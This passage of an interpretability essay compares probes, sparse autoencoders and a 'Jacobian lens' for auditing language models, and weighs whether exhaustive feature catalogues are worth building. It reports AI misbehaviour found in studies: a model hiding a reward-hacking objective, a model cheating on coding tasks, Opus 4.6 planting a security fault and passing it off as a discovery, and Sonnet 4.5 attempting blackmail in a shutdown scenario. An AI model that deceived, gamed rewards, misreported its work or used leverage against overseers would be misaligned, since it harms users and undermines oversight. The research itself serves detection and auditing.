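The group trained its detectors on 4,046 requests. It made the task harder by adding jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer forbidden questions, to some of the harmful requests. It also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous-sounding text contained. The most important test used 3,850 requests from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the training data.

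The linear probe ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one about 99.9 percent of the time, even among the new requests. The group had expected a detector built from a few clear features to do better on the new requests, because it would ignore accidental patterns in the training examples. The best single dictionary entry could not even fit those examples. A combination of about 20 entries could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new requests. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

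Another result helps to explain why. The group trained probes on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activity instead of the activity itself. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, this lowered the score by 0.0018 on familiar kinds of request and by 0.048 on new ones, about 27 times as much. The dictionary had lost information that mattered mainly for new kinds of request.

The dictionary did help in a way the group had not planned, by exposing a flaw in the examples. One of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and it separated them because only the harmless examples included questions. The group corrected the examples, which probably helped the linear probe too and so made the comparison slightly unfair to the dictionary.

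*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, reports similar results on a wide range of data sets. Dictionaries occasionally did better than simpler methods, but adding them to a combination of those methods brought no consistent improvement. The simpler methods could also find faults in the data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the group recalls that early results for dictionaries kept looking promising until the researchers tried harder to find a strong method to compare them with.

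An Anthropic group did find a slight advantage for dictionaries in detecting biology-related misuse. "Harmful intent" may also be a poor test, since it depends on the labeller's judgement and may not be a simple combination of features in the network. But these tests agree well enough to show that someone who already knows what to look for should usually try a probe first.

Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports the same conclusion. Nanda (2025) used it in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to explain his team's change of direction. The model's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to make a steering vector, a direction that represents the difference between two situations. When they subtracted it from the model's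 activity, the model misbehaved in about 8 percent of tests. According to Google DeepMind, dictionaries did no better.

The Google team concluded that dictionaries are most useful for finding things nobody thought to look for. That use is harder to test, because researchers have to hide something and ask others to find it.

### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. For instance, the model added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models preferred such answers. It had also learned to conceal this objective.

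Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. The successful teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, trick questions and searches of the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model.

This is the best evidence that dictionaries can help find something unexpected, but it does not show how much they added. The successful teams also had the training data, which included documents describing the biases. A company that audits its own model can search the data directly. Dictionaries would matter more if the auditor had the model but not the data, or if a dangerous objective arose without any document describing it.

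Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, later examined the same model with a different tool. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced the work in July. The tool, called the Jacobian lens, requires no second network. For each layer, the group measured how a small change in activity would alter the activity in the final layer, at the current word and later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. This gives a table of numbers J for the layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens converts activity x into

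word scores = U J x,

where U is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final activity into a score for every word. The highest-scoring words are those the activity would tend to make the model produce, either immediately or later. (The lens can name only concepts that are single words or word fragments in the model's vocabulary.)

In the model with the hidden objective, "reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of answers, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a version of the model without the objective. An older, simpler lens, which skips the table J, found neither word in the misaligned model.

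However, the group knew the objective and was looking for those two words. An auditor who did not know it would have had to pick them out from lists dominated by words such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant". The result shows that the information was there, but not that such an auditor would have found it.

The lens also worked on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Researchers gave the model 40 ordinary coding requests, and the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" as the model began to answer. These words hardly ever appeared for an honest version of the model. The lens showed no signal on subjects other than coding, so an auditor who asked about the wrong subject would have missed the problem even with a good tool.

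### What the 2026 audits used

By 2026 Anthropic's researchers were applying the lens to cases from audits of models meant for the public. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a security fault in some software, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens gave "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" as the model started to add the fault, before its text mentioned deception. The researchers selected these cases, so they don't show how often the lens would catch such behaviour.

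Another case was an experiment with a well-known test scenario, in which Sonnet 4.5 reads emails that reveal an executive's affair and his plan to shut the model down. As the model read them, the lens picked up words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The group removed the directions for about 30 words like "fake" and "fictional" and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

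The researchers did not need a complete description of the model for this. They read the lens, hypothesised that the model behaved well because it recognised the test, and checked by removing the directions linked to that recognition. The model still refused to blackmail anyone in 93 percent of runs, so recognising the test explains only part of its good behaviour.

Typically, about 25 of the lens's word directions are active at once, and together they explain no more than 10 percent of the variance in the network's activity. To test whether the rest mattered, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of, say, a sport. They split its representation of that sport into a part made of lens directions, typically 6 or 7 percent of the variance, and a remainder, then swapped one part or the other for that of a different sport before the model answered. Swapping the lens part put the new sport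 among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the remainder. So a description that explained 93 percent of the variance could still leave out most of what determines the model's answer.

The group found a sparse autoencoder's large dictionary useful as a reference for checking what the lens, a more selective tool, leaves out. Of the million entries for one layer, at most about 15 percent lined up closely with the lens's directions. Many of the others dealt with grammar or bookkeeping, such as recognising the first digit of a page range in a citation.

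Like exome sequencing, the lens can miss a serious fault outside the part it selects. When the group suppressed the lens's directions, the model lost most of its ability to reason silently in several steps, but it could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions. The group warns that a bad habit the model had practised enough might likewise need no silent reasoning and never appear in the lens. This possibility is a good reason not to rely on the lens alone.

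### The case for a catalogue

The argument for describing networks exhaustively rests on four claims that people also made for the genome project:

- A shared catalogue saves researchers from repeating the same searches.
- Nobody can form a hypothesis about a danger they have not imagined.
- A catalogue will have uses that nobody planned.
- Tools improve when people use them on a large scale.

All four turned out to be at least partly true of the human genome. Whether they justify the same approach to neural networks depends mainly on how long a catalogue stays useful and what researchers could do instead.

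**Repeated searches.** Suppose a catalogue costs C to make, and a search costs a without it and b with it. If people carry out n searches while the catalogue is still useful, it pays for itself when

n(a − b) > C.

In 1988 the National Research Council could assume that n and a were both large, and the human genome was not going to change soon. Searching a neural network for a known concept takes little work, because a probe needs only labelled examples. A catalogue of a network's contents also goes out of date quickly. Sonnet 4.5 was nine months old when Gurnee and colleagues published their work on it, and by then Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

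This favours catalogues that researchers can easily remake for each model. Remaking the Jacobian lens for a new model takes far less work than remaking Gemma Scope 2. A catalogue that takes a lot of work makes more sense for an open model that many laboratories keep studying after its developer has replaced it, as biologists keep studying yeast. A dictionary for one model can also help people working on another. Smith and colleagues suggest using it to check a data set before training a larger model, since faults like the missing question marks are in the data.

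A catalogue would last longer if features carried over from one model to the next, but researchers disagree about how much they do. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and his colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training, and found that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons had a close counterpart in the other models. Neurons may be the wrong units to compare, however. The Jacobian lens gave similar results across several Claude models, but those results concern the models' general organisation, and a catalogue of individual features would need a much closer match.

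Yeast and humans share genes because they inherited them from a common ancestor. Networks that different companies train from scratch have only similar data and tasks in common. Successive versions of one model are more promising, because developers often start from existing weights, so researchers may need to describe only the changes.

Of the arguments for characterising neural networks exhaustively, the genome record best supports the claim that a broad search can reveal dangers nobody has imagined. Nobody had suspected *BCL11A* of controlling fetal haemoglobin or *IDH1* of causing brain tumours until researchers searched widely. Targeted tests of neural networks can miss unimagined dangers in a similar way, because a company can build a probe for deception only after deciding what deception looks like.

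A broad search can find something unexpected, including a danger, without being complete, as the study that led to *BCL11A* did. To show that no dangers remain, however, researchers would need a nearly complete list of the model's features, and they would have to recognise the dangerous ones. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël objects that listing every feature is a poorly specified procedure, and that deception might be spread so thinly across the model that no part is deceptive by itself.

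Existing dictionaries are far from complete. If each dictionary were a random sample of a network's features, the 30 percent overlap that Paulo and Belrose found for Llama would mean that each contained about 30 percent of them. This estimate is very rough, since common features are easier to find and some entries may not be real features. Still, an auditor who searched one dictionary and found nothing could not conclude from this that the model was safe.

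*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) criticised the usual accounts of how interpretability would make AI safer. Richard Ngo replied that this was the wrong way to judge new science, because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. A reader of the Google team's post similarly doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would change.

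*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* answered that this might be true, and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but said too many already did because they enjoy it. Nobody has measured this, so it is hard to say who is right about the balance.

The unplanned uses of the human genome are weaker support for characterising neural networks exhaustively than they seem. Several of them, such as the prenatal blood test, came years after the project had ended and needed the same reference sequence. If a model falls out of use, researchers have less time to find such uses for a catalogue of it. Ngo's argument for neural networks is stronger when it rests on the methods used to make the catalogue, which could last much longer than the catalogue itself.

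Working at scale improves whatever people measure. Sequencing centres cut the cost of a finished base more than tenfold while they worked on the human genome, and they knew this was progress because a cheaper base of the same accuracy is better. Researchers also made sparse autoencoders much larger and improved their reconstruction scores, but reconstruction was probably the wrong thing to measure. Google DeepMind says it did not know what a lower but still substantial error meant, and thinks it would have learned faster by measuring success on tasks.

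### Cheap experiments and automatic labels

Two differences between networks and cells make describing networks easier, though they do not clearly favour either side.

Researchers can change any number in a neural network and run it again within seconds or minutes, whereas yeast biologists needed an international project to delete nearly every gene once. Such quick experiments make it less necessary to collect data in advance, since someone with a question can often answer it directly. They also let researchers compiling a catalogue test what each entry does instead of guessing from the texts that activate it. In both cases, researchers still have to allow for other parts of the network taking over the function of the part they changed.

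Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic combines the two approaches. According to Google DeepMind, the team explores an odd behaviour freely with whatever tools it has until it thinks it knows the cause, and often uses an objective task only at the end to check that explanation. Geneticists work in much the same order when they follow up an association study with experiments.

Language models can now label dictionary entries, which saves people an enormous amount of work. Biologists had nothing comparable when they set out to learn what each gene does. But the usual quality score, an average over all entries, can be very misleading. Imagine a dictionary of 100,000 entries in which 99,000 each respond to one particular pair of words and have perfect labels. The other 1,000 reconstruct almost everything the network does, but nobody can make sense of them. The average score would still be nearly perfect.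 Smith and colleagues therefore recommend giving more weight to entries that are active more often.

### A staged plan

Interpretability researchers could fully describe a small model first and move to larger ones only if the work became cheaper. This would follow the pattern of the 1988 genome plan, with its pilot projects and fivefold improvements.

Supporters of full understanding already lean towards starting with small models. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposes starting with GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and using what researchers learn to explain GPT-2. One reader wanted to begin with single-layer models. Even tiny models are difficult to interpret. In January 2026, a collection called AlgZoo offered researchers models with fewer than 1,500 weights that nobody had yet interpreted.

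GPT-1 has about 117 million weights, and the largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion, or about 230 times as many. If the effort of describing a model grows in proportion to its size, researchers would need between three and four fivefold improvements to describe the larger model for the cost of the smaller one. The 1988 plan needed two. A plan of this kind might look like this:

| Stage | Target | Result that would count against continuing |
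|---|---|---|
| A model the size of GPT-1 | Written explanations replace the model's activity with little loss of performance | Explanations work for chosen circuits but not for randomly chosen parts |
| A model five times larger | An equally good description for the same effort | Effort grows as fast as the model, or faster |
| A current chat model | Auditors with the catalogue find more hidden objectives than auditors with simpler tools | No difference in blind trials |

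OpenAI's sparse models would not yet pass the first stage. The essayist says neurons and connections picked at random from them are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits the team isolated.

Nanda's team has a serious objection to starting with small models. It thinks models such as the smallest GPT-2 are so unlike current ones that researchers may study quirks that don't generalise. The genome pilots give some support to both sides, since the worm genome was a good guide to the human project but the fly genome was a poor guide to the hardest human regions. Studying GPT-1 could show whether a full description is possible, but not whether one would reveal that a model recognises tests, because GPT-1 is not capable enough to recognise them.

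The final stage would need many more auditors than the four teams of 2025. Suppose simpler tools find a hidden objective half the time and a catalogue raises this to 80 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent standard, an experiment needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.3² ≈ 36

independent audits with each set of tools. That would be very expensive with human teams, but AI agents can already carry out some audits. Researchers would have to plant many different objectives and keep the training data from the auditors, since otherwise the auditors could search the data instead of the model.

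The question-by-question approach should also be tested. A company could deposit a labelled catalogue of each model at release while continuing its targeted audits. When someone later discovered a dangerous behaviour that the audits had missed, outside researchers could check whether the labels had already indicated it. If they often had, without too many false alarms, this would be strong evidence that targeted audits are not enough.
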